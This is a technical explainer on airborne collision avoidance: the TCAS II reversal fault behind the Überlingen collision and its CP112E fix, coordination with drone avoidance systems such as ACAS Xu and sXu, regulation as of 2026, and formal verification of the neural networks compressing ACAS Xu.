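Only the aircraft with the lower transponder address could start a reversal. That was the Tupolev (154F38 in hexadecimal, against the Boeing's 894012), whose crew was disregarding its system's advice. The Boeing's system could not have started a reversal even if it had calculated that one was necessary.

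EUROCONTROL's researchers had identified this problem in early 2000 and proposed a fix the same year. There had also been close calls. In one, over Belgium in July 2001, an aircraft climbed past its assigned altitude towards another at 28,000 feet. TCAS advised the first aircraft to climb and the second to descend, but the first aircraft's pilot descended. They passed 108 feet apart vertically. When Chabert replayed the encounter, TCAS version 7.0 reversed its advisories one second before the aircraft were closest, which was too late to help.

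### What version 7.1 changed

The original fix made TCAS check whether its own aircraft was moving against the advisory. This worked only if the aircraft whose pilot was disobeying had the lower address, which was about half the time. Removing the address rule would have made it harder for the new version to work with older ones already in service. The researchers instead developed an enhanced fix, change proposal CP112E, which became part of TCAS II version 7.1. It uses two tests, so the lower-address aircraft can start a reversal whichever pilot is disobeying.

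If the pilot of its own aircraft is flying against the advisory, the system projects the aircraft's actual climb or descent forward instead of assuming that the pilot will comply. It considers reversing the advisory if that path would lead to a near mid-air collision.

Even if its own pilot is obeying, the system can detect that both aircraft are heading for the same height. It checks whether they are within 600 feet of each other vertically and both climbing, or both descending, at more than 1,000 feet per minute. It then projects their paths to the closest point, allowing for uncertainty in the other aircraft's vertical speed. If the gap could be less than 120 feet in two of the last three one-second cycles, it considers reversing its instruction.

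CP112E also relaxes the 100-foot rule, so a reversal is possible while the aircraft are at almost the same altitude. But it waits at least 10 seconds after the first advisory, to give the pilots time to comply, and does not reverse in the last four seconds, when a reversal would be useless. At Überlingen, these limits would have allowed a reversal between 21:35:06 and 21:35:28. Both aircraft were descending at more than 1,000 feet per minute from 21:35:08.

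Suppose TCAS had reversed its instructions at 21:35:12, with 20 seconds left. If the Boeing's pilot had reacted within 2.5 seconds and pulled up as firmly as the designers expect, the Boeing would have ended about 250 feet higher than it was at that moment. The Tupolev would have descended about 700 feet further, and the two aircraft would have passed about 900 feet apart. This assumes the Tupolev's crew would have kept descending, as their own TCAS would then have advised.

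According to EUROCONTROL, version 7.1 became mandatory for larger turbine-engined aeroplanes in Europe on 1 December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision and 15 years after the researchers first described the fault.

### How well the new logic performs

Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar's *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic* reports several independent evaluations of CP112E. Each team generated random encounters, often more than a million, and ran the same ones with the old and new logic. Some encounter models reproduced US or European traffic. Another, specified by ICAO, tested the reversal logic harder but didn't represent any real airspace.

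In some runs both pilots followed their advisories. In others one pilot ignored them and kept to the path the model had generated, which sometimes meant flying directly against the advice. The US teams obtained these risk ratios:

| Encounter model | Both pilots follow, either version | One pilot ignores advisories, version 7.0 | One pilot ignores advisories, CP112E |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 0.023 | 0.097 | 0.081 |
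| European | 0.020 | 0.231 | 0.202 |
| ICAO | 0.010 | 0.422 | 0.320 |

The new logic reduced the risk from an unresponsive pilot by an eighth to a quarter. The size of this risk is much less certain. In a European team's simulations with the ICAO model, the ratio fell from 0.110 to 0.070, far below the US team's figures for the same model. Both teams found that the new logic reduced the risk, and that finding is more reliable than any single number.

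These models understate CP112E's effect on the fault it was designed to fix, because most of their encounters don't involve two aircraft moving the same way. Zeitlin and colleagues also report tests on 250,000 encounters chosen to resemble that situation. The new logic reduced near mid-air collisions by 46% overall. The reduction was only 24% at the lowest altitudes, where the first advisory comes 15 to 20 seconds before the aircraft meet and leaves little time to detect that a pilot isn't complying. It was about 10% when pilots responded slowly, after nine seconds and at no more than 500 feet per minute.

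### How often pilots disobey

The case for the new logic, CP112E, depended on how often pilots follow advisories. CP112E prevents some near collisions but occasionally causes one that the old logic would have avoided. In the European model, the two effects balanced when pilots complied about 99% of the time. The old logic was very slightly safer above that rate, but below it the risk of keeping the old logic quickly rose to about seven times the risk of upgrading.

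Actual compliance was far below 99%. From mid-1994, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory recorded advisories and flight paths around Boston. Zeitlin and colleagues write that most pilots in these data did not respond promptly and correctly, and that a "relatively high percentage" moved in the opposite direction. A response could be late, too weak or in the wrong direction. A weak response leaves a smaller gap than planned, and one in the wrong direction can undo the other aircraft's manoeuvre.

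According to Zeitlin and colleagues, a pilot may not comply because of a conflicting instruction from a controller, a belief that the other aircraft is in sight, a high workload or a misread display. Sight is a poor guide at night. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's commander saw the Boeing almost a minute before the collision, but the aircraft were approaching each other at about 710 knots, and the BFU found that neither crew could have judged the distance by eye until the last few seconds.

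It is harder to say how often disobedience creates the dangerous pattern in which both aircraft move the same way. One large European airline had two such events in 14 months, or one per 211,000 flight hours. Combining this rate with an estimated 0.46% chance of collision in each event, Zeitlin and colleagues predicted one mid-air collision in Europe every four years. With only two events, however, the 95% confidence interval for the event rate allows anything from about one collision a year to one in 30 years, before any uncertainty about the 0.46%. Even one collision in 30 years was enough to justify fixing a fault in a system meant as the last defence against collision.

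### What a reversal cannot repair

CP112E is based on the assumption that an aircraft moving against its advisory will continue to do so, and it reverses the obedient aircraft's advisory accordingly. If the disobedient pilot starts following the original advisory just as the reversal arrives, the two aircraft are again moving in the same direction.

Six seconds after TCAS advised a climb, the Tupolev's pilot pulled back on the control column and the descent stopped getting steeper. Three seconds later he pushed the column forward again. A system that reversed its advice at the first sign of disobedience would risk reacting to hesitation like this, which is a good reason to wait 10 seconds. But waiting takes time that the obedient pilot needs for the new manoeuvre.

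A reversal also works only if at least one pilot obeys it. If one crew has switched its advisories off, or its aircraft has no working TCAS, the other crew has to do all the avoiding. CP112E helps less in these encounters. When the other crew responded normally, it reduced the risk ratio from 0.231 to 0.221 in the European model and from 0.286 to 0.262 in the ICAO model.

### Would automatic response solve the problem?

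The simulations suggest that making the second pilot comply would help much more than improving the reversal logic. In the European model, CP112E cut the risk ratio from 0.231 to 0.202 when one pilot ignored advisories. When that pilot followed them, the ratio fell to 0.020. The autopilot could fly the advisory instead, using a function Airbus has developed. This prevents hesitation, weak responses and errors from misread displays, as long as the function is switched on and working.

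Some risk would remain even if pilots followed every advisory. Chabert describes an encounter in which both pilots did so and still passed less than 100 feet apart. One aircraft was climbing quickly past its assigned altitude towards another that was flying level. TCAS issued an advisory for the first to keep climbing and one for the second to descend, so that the first would end up above the second. But the climbing pilot had already started to level off, so TCAS reversed both advisories, just as he was increasing his climb again to comply with the original one. Without the reversal, they would have passed more than 400 feet apart. CP112E blocks reversals like this one. An autopilot would respond to advisories sooner, but a heavy aircraft would still need time to change direction.

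An autopilot also can't detect when an advisory is based on bad data. If a faulty altimeter or a missing coordination message leads to a wrong advisory, the autopilot will follow it as promptly as it would a correct one. Chabert's risk ratios account for ordinary altimeter errors but not for errors in how TCAS tracks the other aircraft, so they leave out some of the failures that would remain even if every aircraft responded automatically.

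Making the response automatic does not settle whether the pilot or the automatic system is in charge. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's pilot switched off the autopilot's control of height in the same second that TCAS advised a climb, because he was already following the controller. An automatic response that worked through the autopilot would have had no effect. To prevent the collision, it would have had to override the pilot.

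Designers could give TCAS that power, but its advice should not always take priority. The Tupolev's manual gave priority to the ground proximity warning, which alerts pilots when they are about to fly into terrain. If that warning sounds while TCAS is advising a descent, the crew should climb, even though TCAS is advising the other aircraft to climb too. The crew then has a good reason to break the agreement, but the other aircraft's system still has to detect the climb and respond in time.

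## Do avoidance systems of different design work together?

Different companies build TCAS II units, but all the units implement one published logic for avoiding collisions. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) requires large turbine-powered aeroplanes to carry either version 7.1 of that logic or its successor, ACAS Xa. ACAS Xa also has a single logic, and its standard is *ED-256A* (2023) from EUROCAE, the European body that sets technical standards for aviation equipment. Manufacturers can choose their own hardware and write their own software, as long as the output matches the published algorithm.

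Two units from rival manufacturers are therefore less independent than they look. That makes coordination easier, because engineers only have to check one logic against itself, but it also means the units share faults. The weak reversal logic in the Überlingen collision was part of version 7.0, so a unit from another manufacturer would have had it too.

TCAS II and ACAS Xa use different logics, but they can still coordinate because they issue the same kinds of vertical advisories and exchange the same messages. Coordination is harder between an airliner that avoids collisions by climbing or descending and a drone that avoids them by turning.

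### A drone that only turns

A turn by one aircraft can conflict with a climb by another. A drone whose avoidance system only tells it to turn can still climb or descend while turning, and TCAS II chooses its advisory by assuming that the other aircraft will keep flying straight.

*Interoperability of Horizontal and Vertical Resolution Advisories* (Londner, 2015) describes how two different systems could fail to work together. An airliner is descending towards a drone that is climbing slowly, close to its maximum altitude. TCAS tells the airliner's pilot to keep descending and pass below the drone. At about the same time, the drone's system tells the drone to turn. The drone can't turn and keep climbing so close to its limit, so it descends too, while the airliner is trying to pass below it.

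To measure the risk, Londner simulated several million encounters based on US radar data. The manned aircraft had either TCAS II or a development version of ACAS Xa, and the drone had the part of ACAS Xu that advises turns. To make the test harsh, Londner had the drone ignore its first advice to turn and, five seconds later, change its vertical speed towards the manned aircraft's intended path. If the manned aircraft was going to pass above, for example, the drone climbed faster. The changes ranged from 0 to 1,500 feet per minute, and the drone's maximum vertical speed was 500, 1,000 or 1,500 feet per minute.

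For comparison, Londner calculated risk ratios of 0.030 for TCAS and 0.014 for ACAS Xa against an aircraft that had a transponder but no avoidance system.

With TCAS, the drone added no risk above the baseline as long as it changed its vertical speed by no more than 500 feet per minute. Larger changes raised the risk, especially if the drone could climb and descend quickly. The risk with ACAS Xa was lower than with TCAS at every setting, and always below the TCAS baseline. But against a drone that could climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the risk with ACAS Xa could exceed that system's own, stricter baseline even when the change in vertical speed was small.

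The size of the drone's change in vertical speed matters because it can cancel the separation an airliner gains by climbing. If the airliner starts to climb at 1,500 feet per minute and the drone below it speeds up its own climb by the same amount, the airliner gains no separation. If the drone speeds up by 500 feet per minute, the airliner loses only a third of the gain. The limit of 500 is not precise, because Londner capped the drone's vertical speed but not the baseline aircraft's, so part of the favourable result comes from simulating a slower aircraft.

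The danger also depends on when the drone changes its vertical speed. TCAS can take an early change into account when it chooses an advisory, and by the time of a late change the aircraft are usually already safe. In the runs with the largest changes, Londner found that TCAS issued its first advisory an average of 7.0 seconds after the drone's system did, but only 2.7 seconds after it in the encounters that ended in a near mid-air collision. Both aircraft took five seconds to respond, so in a typical near collision the drone changed its vertical speed about two seconds after TCAS had chosen an advisory and before the pilot had started to follow it.

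The dangerous moment was different with ACAS Xa. In the near collisions, it issued its advisory an average of 1.3 seconds before the drone's system did. A drone may therefore change its vertical speed at a moment that is harmless with one system but dangerous with the other. However, Londner attributes a substantial part of the risk with ACAS Xa to unwanted reversals in the version tested, which later versions were expected to avoid.

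The results were much better when the drone turned as advised. The risk then fell below the baseline at every setting except TCAS against a drone that could change its vertical speed by the full 1,500 feet per minute.

### Making only the drone comply

Londner also tested a one-sided arrangement called responsive coordination. Whenever the manned aircraft received an advisory, the drone had to obey the matching restriction, either "do not climb" or "do not descend". The drone placed no restriction on the manned aircraft.

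In one simulated encounter, a manned aircraft and a drone approach each other almost head-on, and TCAS advises the manned aircraft to climb. Without coordination, the drone increases its climb to 1,500 feet per minute and they nearly collide. With responsive coordination, the drone levels off and they avoid the near collision.

This arrangement brought the risk below the baseline for both TCAS and ACAS Xa at every setting, even though the drone still ignored its advice to turn. So it can be enough for one side to adapt, if it does so reliably. A practical advantage is that all the aircraft already carrying TCAS II can keep their existing logic.

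The simulated drone always learned of the other aircraft's advisory and always complied, which a real drone might not be able to do. Londner gives the example of a drone near its maximum altitude, which could have to give up its turn to obey an order not to descend. Londner also stresses that the study covered only one turning system, which had perfect information about the other aircraft's position.

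### Where drones get no vertical guidance

Some drones can't obey a restriction because they don't receive one. For these drones, the US standards body RTCA made a different rule, under which detect-and-avoid systems withhold vertical guidance before TCAS can issue an advisory. These systems help a drone's remote pilot keep a safe distance from other traffic and usually act earlier than a last-resort system such as TCAS.

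When another aircraft comes close enough to be in what RTCA calls the collision avoidance region, the drone's system stops suggesting altitudes and limits any vertical speed it suggests to within 500 feet per minute of the current one. This restriction is based on Londner's study.

The region has to be large enough that the aircraft always enter it before TCAS issues an advisory. But if it is too large, the remote pilot loses vertical guidance while a climb or descent would still be a safe way to keep clear. Thipphavong, Cone and Lee (2017), in *Ensuring Interoperability between UAS Detect-and-Avoid and Manned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, compared three definitions in 1.3 million simulated encounters. All three require the aircraft to be within about 50 seconds of their closest approach, and count any aircraft within 1.1 nautical miles as already there. They differ in the vertical condition:

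| Vertical condition | TCAS advisory comes before the region | TCAS advisory comes but aircraft never enter the region | Aircraft enter the region before the drone's own warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same altitude within 50 seconds **and** predicted gap under 800 feet | 6.2% | 16.5% | 0.1% |
| Same altitude within 50 seconds **or** predicted gap under 800 feet | 0% | 0% | 23.8% |
| Same altitude within 50 seconds **or** current gap under 800 feet | 0% | 0% | 3.2% |

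The percentages in the two middle columns are shares of the encounters with a TCAS advisory. Those in the last column are shares of the encounters in which the aircraft entered the region.

The "and" definition failed in one of the simplest encounters, when two aircraft fly level at the same altitude. The vertical gap isn't closing, so the formula gives no time at which they will reach the same altitude, and the condition is never met even if they are flying straight at each other. Slow descents also caused problems. In one case, a manned aircraft was 592 feet above the drone and descending at 500 feet per minute, so it was 71 seconds from the drone's altitude. That put it outside the region but close enough for TCAS to issue an advisory.

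Using the predicted gap with "or" solved this problem but restricted the drone too early. For example, the region could include a manned aircraft still more than 2,000 feet above the drone if it was descending fast enough to reach the drone's altitude. Thipphavong and colleagues therefore recommended the version with the current gap, and RTCA accepted it for its detect-and-avoid standard.

The zeros for this version are credible because its limits are at least as wide as the widest that TCAS II uses for advisories, which are 35 seconds, 1.1 nautical miles and 800 feet. The simulations cover only about 136,000 different encounters, since each one appears ten times with different turn and climb rates that the drone's system considered but the drone never flew. The simulations also had no sensor errors, and neither aircraft manoeuvred. They show which alert comes first, but they don't measure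 how many collisions the rule prevents.

### Messages with two parts

ACAS Xu can advise a drone to climb or descend, turn, or do both at once. It chooses the vertical and horizontal manoeuvres separately, and one advisory may come before the other. According to EUROCONTROL, its coordination messages therefore have two independent parts, one about passing above or below and one about passing left or right.

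Two aircraft with ACAS Xu can coordinate both vertically and horizontally, but TCAS II and ACAS Xa coordinate with it only vertically. This lets designers add turns to a new system without changing the older ones.

The vertical part follows much the same rules as between two airliners, with an exception. If the aircraft with the higher transponder address chooses an advisory that crosses the other's altitude, the aircraft with the lower address has three seconds to make it reverse to one that doesn't.

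Two aircraft that move in opposite directions to avoid a collision may not contribute equally to the separation between them. A normal climb advisory from a drone's ACAS Xu requires 1,000 feet per minute, while one from an airliner's TCAS II requires 1,500. In 20 seconds at those rates, the drone would contribute about 333 feet of separation and the airliner 500. ACAS Xu can partly make up for a drone's limited performance by issuing its advisory earlier.

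ACAS Xu also suggests manoeuvres to keep clear of traffic before an advisory is necessary. It doesn't coordinate these suggestions by message, but they still have to be compatible with any advisory issued on board the other aircraft.

### Which aircraft count as peers

TCAS II and ACAS Xa are designed for aircraft that can climb at 2,500 feet per minute and exchange individually addressed radio messages. EUROCONTROL's guide calls such aircraft peers. The designers of ACAS Xa also prepared for future systems on aircraft that don't meet these conditions. The aircraft would exchange messages listing the coordination methods they support, and one could signal that the others should not treat it as a peer.

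The distinction matters for the tie-break, in which the aircraft with the higher transponder address has to reverse. If a slow-climbing drone counted as a peer and had the lower address, an airliner would have to reverse for an aircraft that could add little to the separation. If the drone announced that it was not a peer, designers could give the airliner priority whatever its address, much as in Londner's one-sided arrangement.

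Some future systems may also lack the radio equipment that TCAS II uses for coordination. ACAS Xa can instead send its coordination information in a message over ADS-B, the system aircraft use to regularly broadcast their position and speed.

### Small drones that airliners cannot detect

ACAS sXu is for small drones, typically under 25 kilograms, that fly beyond their pilot's sight without help from air traffic control. It doesn't coordinate with TCAS II or ACAS Xa. The drones it is designed for have no transponder or ADS-B transmitter, so TCAS II, ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu can't detect them. The drone has to do all the avoiding, using the manned aircraft's broadcasts and its own sensors.

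This prevents the two systems from reacting to each other and choosing the same direction. But the airliner may still climb or descend for another reason, such as a TCAS advisory about a third aircraft. The drone would receive no message about that advisory and would have to detect the movement itself. The drone normally responds automatically within a second of its own advisory, but a standard climb or descent is only 500 feet per minute.

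When two small drones meet, each may react to the other, so they need to coordinate. ACAS sXu's designers intended the drones to do this over a direct radio link, but according to EUROCONTROL the link was not yet available in April 2025.

Some drone manufacturers use their own avoidance systems, which don't necessarily follow the ACAS Xu standard. EUROCONTROL warns that these systems' manoeuvres "may or may not be compatible" with those of TCAS II or ACAS X.

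### What a new system owes to existing ones

In 2020, RTCA and EUROCAE published a standard, numbered DO-382 and ED-264, for how different avoidance systems should interact. According to RTCA's *Minimum Aviation System Performance Standards* (2020), the standard's main objective is to keep new systems from degrading the operation of existing ones, and anyone writing the detailed standard for a new system should use it as guidance. EUROCAE's *Minimum Aviation System Performance Standards* (2020) recommends compliance as one way to ensure that a system interacts acceptably with others.

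The standard covers only this interaction. It doesn't specify how well a system must avoid collisions, and compliance doesn't guarantee that regulators will approve the system. It describes coordination messages over ADS-B for future systems, but the transponder standards at the time didn't provide for sending them. According to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, engineers still had to confirm that the extra transmissions would stay within acceptable limits.

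Requiring new systems to adapt to existing ones is practical because updating the existing fleet is slow. The fix for the reversal fault took 15 years to become mandatory in Europe. But this also lets old designs constrain new ones, and which system has to adapt depends on which was introduced first rather than which works better.

Even if two new systems each work well with TCAS II, they may not work well with each other. Modified Voltage Potential, which is compatible with two other algorithms but not always with itself, shows that compatibility in one pairing doesn't guarantee it in another. Five designs make 15 pairings to test, including each design with itself, and ten make 55. A shared message format reduces this work because each developer can check a system against the format instead of against every competitor. Particular pairs still need simulation, since problems such as Londner's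 timing effects can differ between pairs.

### Which systems are available in 2026

ACAS Xa has international and European approval, but US regulators have not made it mandatory. The FAA agreed in 2026 to update its standards for collision avoidance systems. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the agency did not commit to requiring ACAS X, and the system could be years from widespread use.

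The equipment that supports ACAS Xu is still being developed. Unmanned Airspace, a news site, reports that new FAA standards for detect-and-avoid equipment took effect in February 2026 and include radar designed to support ACAS Xu. In June, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-355* (2026) invited comments on a draft standard for equipment that tracks other aircraft for ACAS Xu and ACAS Xr. ACAS sXu has had a US standard since 2022, and EUROCAE's *European Industry Position Report on RTCA SC-147 ACAS sXu* (2024) assesses whether it could also work in the European Union.

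ACAS Xr is a newer version for helicopters. Finishing it became more urgent after an airliner and a US Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, killing 67 people. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, asked RTCA to finish the ACAS Xr standard and asked the FAA, once it was finished, to require the system on all helicopters flying in the controlled airspace around the busiest airports. In March 2026, RTCA (2026) still listed the standard as in progress, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-354* (2026) invited comments on a draft until 4 May.

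The ALERT Act, a bill that the US House of Representatives has passed, would start the process of making ACAS Xa mandatory on airliners and ACAS Xr on civil helicopters near the busiest airports. The NTSB objects that the helicopter provision leaves out military aircraft, although the helicopter that collided near Washington belonged to the Army. Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, reports that House and Senate leaders agreed in principle on civil aviation provisions on 17 November, while negotiations over military aircraft continued. The agreement would require many more aircraft to carry ADS-B receivers, which show pilots nearby traffic but don't by themselves coordinate manoeuvres.

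Even if the ALERT Act becomes law, the final rule could take four years. Under the timetable in the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), an advisory committee would have one year to report, and the FAA would have 18 months to propose a rule and another 18 months to make it final. Airlines would then have until a later deadline to refit their existing aircraft, so new avoidance systems will probably have to work with TCAS II well into the 2030s.

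## What has been proved about neural networks that choose avoidance manoeuvres?

Most of the evidence that avoidance systems work comes from simulation, which only tests the encounters it includes. For one family of neural networks, which advise a drone to turn left or right, researchers have tried to prove that no dangerous encounter exists. They have proved many statements about what these networks advise at a single moment, but proving that the advice keeps two aircraft apart over a whole encounter is much harder. Bak and Tran (2022) attempted this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, but their program found collisions instead, usually in less than a minute. They obtained a proof for very fast aircraft, but it covers a modified version of the networks and assumes that the other aircraft flies in a straight line.

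### From a two-gigabyte table to 45 small networks

In the early prototype of ACAS Xu that researchers compressed into neural networks, the table for turns took up more than 2 gigabytes. According to Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, there was concern about fitting it into certified avionics hardware, which has little memory. The prototype has seven inputs:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
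| Distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) |
| Direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's nose | Any |
| Intruder's heading relative to the ownship's | Any |
| Ownship's speed | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | 0 to 100 seconds |
| Previous advisory | One of five |

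Each of the five outputs is a score for one advisory, and lower scores are better. The advisories are "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees per second). Because the prototype only advises turns, the only altitude information it uses is the time until the two aircraft are at the same height, which is zero if they already are.

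The first compressed version was a single network. To speed up lookups, researchers replaced it with 45 smaller ones, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the countdown. Each network takes the remaining five inputs and has 300 neurons, in six layers of 50. Each has about 13,300 adjustable numbers, and together they have about 600,000. At four bytes per number, the networks fill 2.4 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the space the table needed.

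A network this small can't reproduce every entry in the table. Errors matter most when they change which advisory comes out best, so Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, penalised such errors at least 40 times as heavily when they trained networks for two simplified systems of their own. The networks still chose the same advisory as the table in only 94.9% of cases for one system and 97.9% for the other. A different choice can sometimes be better, because the table has gaps between its entries and a network varies smoothly across them, but such choices have to be checked.

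The standardised ACAS Xu still uses tables, so it may not share a fault that makes the networks cause a collision, and a proof about the networks doesn't show that ACAS Xu is safe.

### Splitting a network into cases

An open-loop property is a statement about what a network outputs for a given range of inputs at a single moment. One such property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching. The range contains infinitely many inputs, so nobody can test them all.

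Each neuron in these networks multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results to a fixed offset. If the total is positive, the neuron is called active and outputs the total. Otherwise it is called inactive and outputs zero. Engineers call this output function a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. If the same neurons were active for every input in the range, the whole network would reduce to linear equations, which computers solve quickly. But many neurons are active for some of these inputs and inactive for others, which makes proofs harder.

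A network with two neurons, adapted from the Reluplex paper, shows how a program deals with this. The network has one input, *x*, and one output:

*y* = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*)

(The paper describes the output as identical to the input, which is true only if *x* is zero or more.)

Suppose *x* lies between −1 and 1, and the aim is to prove that *y* always stays below 1.5. The program looks for a counterexample, meaning an *x* in this range for which *y* is at least 1.5. Neither neuron can output more than 1, so *y* can't exceed 2, but that isn't enough to rule out 1.5. The program therefore splits the problem according to the state of the first neuron:

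| First neuron | What follows | Largest possible *y* |
|---|---|---|
| Active (*x* is zero or more) | The second neuron outputs 0, so *y* = *x* | 1 |
| Inactive (*x* is zero or less) | The first neuron outputs 0, so *y* = −*x* | 1 |

Neither case reaches 1.5, so there is no counterexample and the property holds. In this example, splitting one neuron also settled the state of the other. In the worst case, though, a program would have to check every combination of active and inactive neurons, and 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number.

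Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, splits neurons only as a last resort. It extends simplex, a standard algorithm for linear equations and inequalities, by temporarily allowing a neuron's output to differ from the value its input should produce. To find an *x* between 0 and 1 that makes *y* at least 0.5, it first sets *y* to 0.5. It then sets the first neuron's output, that neuron's input and *x* to 0.5, in that order. The second neuron's input becomes −0.5, which correctly gives an output of 0. All the values are now consistent, so the program has found an answer without splitting a neuron.

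In the experiments, Reluplex split a neuron only after five attempts to repair it. Splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle all the others. Reluplex solved each of eight simple test problems in 93 seconds or less, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three within the four-hour limit.

### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues then tested ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, some on nearly all 45 networks and others on just one. The times below are totals for the checks that finished:

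| Property | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant and much slower intruder: the cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Held for 41 networks, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2. Distant and much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Held for 1 network, failed for 35 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder close, straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Held for 42 networks | 7.8 |
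| 4. Intruder close, straight ahead and moving away more slowly than the ownship follows: never "clear of conflict" | Held for 42 networks | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Held | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | Held | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Timed out | |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Failed | 11 |
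| 9. Intruder nearby, previous advisory "weak right": "strong left" | Held | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away, previous advisory "strong left": "clear of conflict" | Held | 5.5 |

Of the 171 checks, 130 succeeded, 36 found a counterexample and 5 timed out. The researchers decided that the 35 failures of property 2 were acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may keep advising it even when the intruder is far away. The check of property 8 revealed a real discrepancy between the network and the table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

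These results were a large advance in neural network verification, but some of the properties have little to do with preventing collisions. Property 3 covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, with the two aircraft closing at 1,940 feet per second or more. If they are at the same altitude, they will meet in less than a second, and no turn can help. Property 5 applies when the intruder is at the same altitude and 250 to 400 feet away, which is already inside the 500 feet that defines a near mid-air collision. Julian and Kochenderfer describe such properties as sanity checks that a network should pass but that don't guarantee safety over time.

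The word "proved" also needs a small qualification, because Reluplex uses ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues regularly measured the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledge that this doesn't strictly guarantee a correct answer.

### From days to minutes

The ten properties became a standard test in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for programs that verify neural networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 186 ACAS Xu checks, which cover the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. Each program has 116 seconds per check. When researchers first ran these checks, some took days and some never finished.

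α,β-CROWN, from a team led by researchers at the University of Illinois, won the 2025 competition overall. It calculates upper and lower limits on a network's outputs and, if those limits are too loose, splits the problem into cases. An ACAS Xu network, with about 13,000 parameters, is small for the competition. The largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million.

Verification programs can have bugs, and a false proof could be worse than none. The organisers therefore award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. They also include a set of problems in which every property is false but the counterexamples are hard to find, so a program that reports a proof for any of them probably has a bug.

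The next competition was due to take place in Lisbon on 24 and 25 July 2026, according to *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026). By then, MathWorks had also published *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a worked example that takes users of its engineering software through all the ACAS Xu checks.

Each of these checks covers only a single advisory, so a network could pass all of them and still give a series of reasonable-looking advisories that ends in a collision.

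### Following a whole encounter

Closed-loop verification covers a whole encounter, in which each advisory changes the next situation. Julian and Kochenderfer did this for their two simplified systems: VerticalCAS, which advises climbs and descents, and HorizontalCAS, which advises turns. Both take their inspiration from early versions of ACAS X. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the possible situations into small cells.
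2. For each cell, use a verification program to find every advisory that the network could give anywhere inside it.
3. Assume that the network might give any of these advisories, and work out every cell the aircraft could reach one second later.
4. Repeat until a near mid-air collision becomes possible, or until the set of reachable cells stops changing.

Steps 2 and 3 include some combinations of position and advisory that can't occur, so a collision the method finds may be an artefact of the approximation. If the method finds no route to a collision, there isn't one.

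For VerticalCAS, the method needed 52.5 million queries and 5.5 hours of processor time. It proved that the aircraft would be at least 390 feet apart vertically when they met, provided the intruder flew level and the pilot accelerated exactly as expected (12.2 feet per second squared for a first climb or descent). The proof still worked when the pilot's acceleration could differ from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but the guaranteed gap shrank to 101 feet. When the difference could be up to 6 feet per second squared, the gap fell to 12 feet and the proof failed.

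When Julian and Kochenderfer modelled a slow pilot, who might follow any advisory from the previous three seconds, near mid-air collisions became possible. Suppose the intruder is slightly above and the network advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an earlier instruction to climb. The ownship passes through the intruder's altitude, so the network switches its advice to a climb just as the pilot begins to descend. This cycle can repeat indefinitely. Forbidding a second reversal restored the proof. TCAS II also limits reversals.

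HorizontalCAS was harder to verify, requiring 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time even though the researchers fixed the ownship's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185. If the ownship turned at exactly the expected rate and the intruder flew straight, the aircraft stayed at least 1,046 feet apart. But the proof failed if either aircraft's turn rate could vary even slightly. The researchers then retrained the networks to give advice more readily, which also produced more alerts. The proof held for this version with turn-rate variations of 0.2 degrees per second, so the intruder could curve gently, at a rate that would take half an hour to complete a circle.

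The method could no longer rule out a collision after either of two other changes. When both aircraft flew at the same speed, it failed partly because the approximation let the intruder get closer than it really could. When the measured position could be off by 5% of the distance, many cells allowed both "strong left" and "strong right", so the network might keep switching between them until the aircraft collided. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest the same remedy as for slow pilots, a rule or penalty that discourages repeated reversals.

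### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran set out to verify the 45 ACAS Xu networks themselves, over their full range of speeds. Earlier closed-loop proofs for these networks had covered only specific encounters with a small range of starting positions. They made the task as easy as they reasonably could:

- The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed.
- The ownship also keeps a constant speed, and follows every advisory exactly and immediately.
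- The sensors are perfect.
- After "clear of conflict", the ownship flies straight on, although a real pilot would be free to turn.

A real system has to cope with much more than this, so it should at least be safe under these assumptions.

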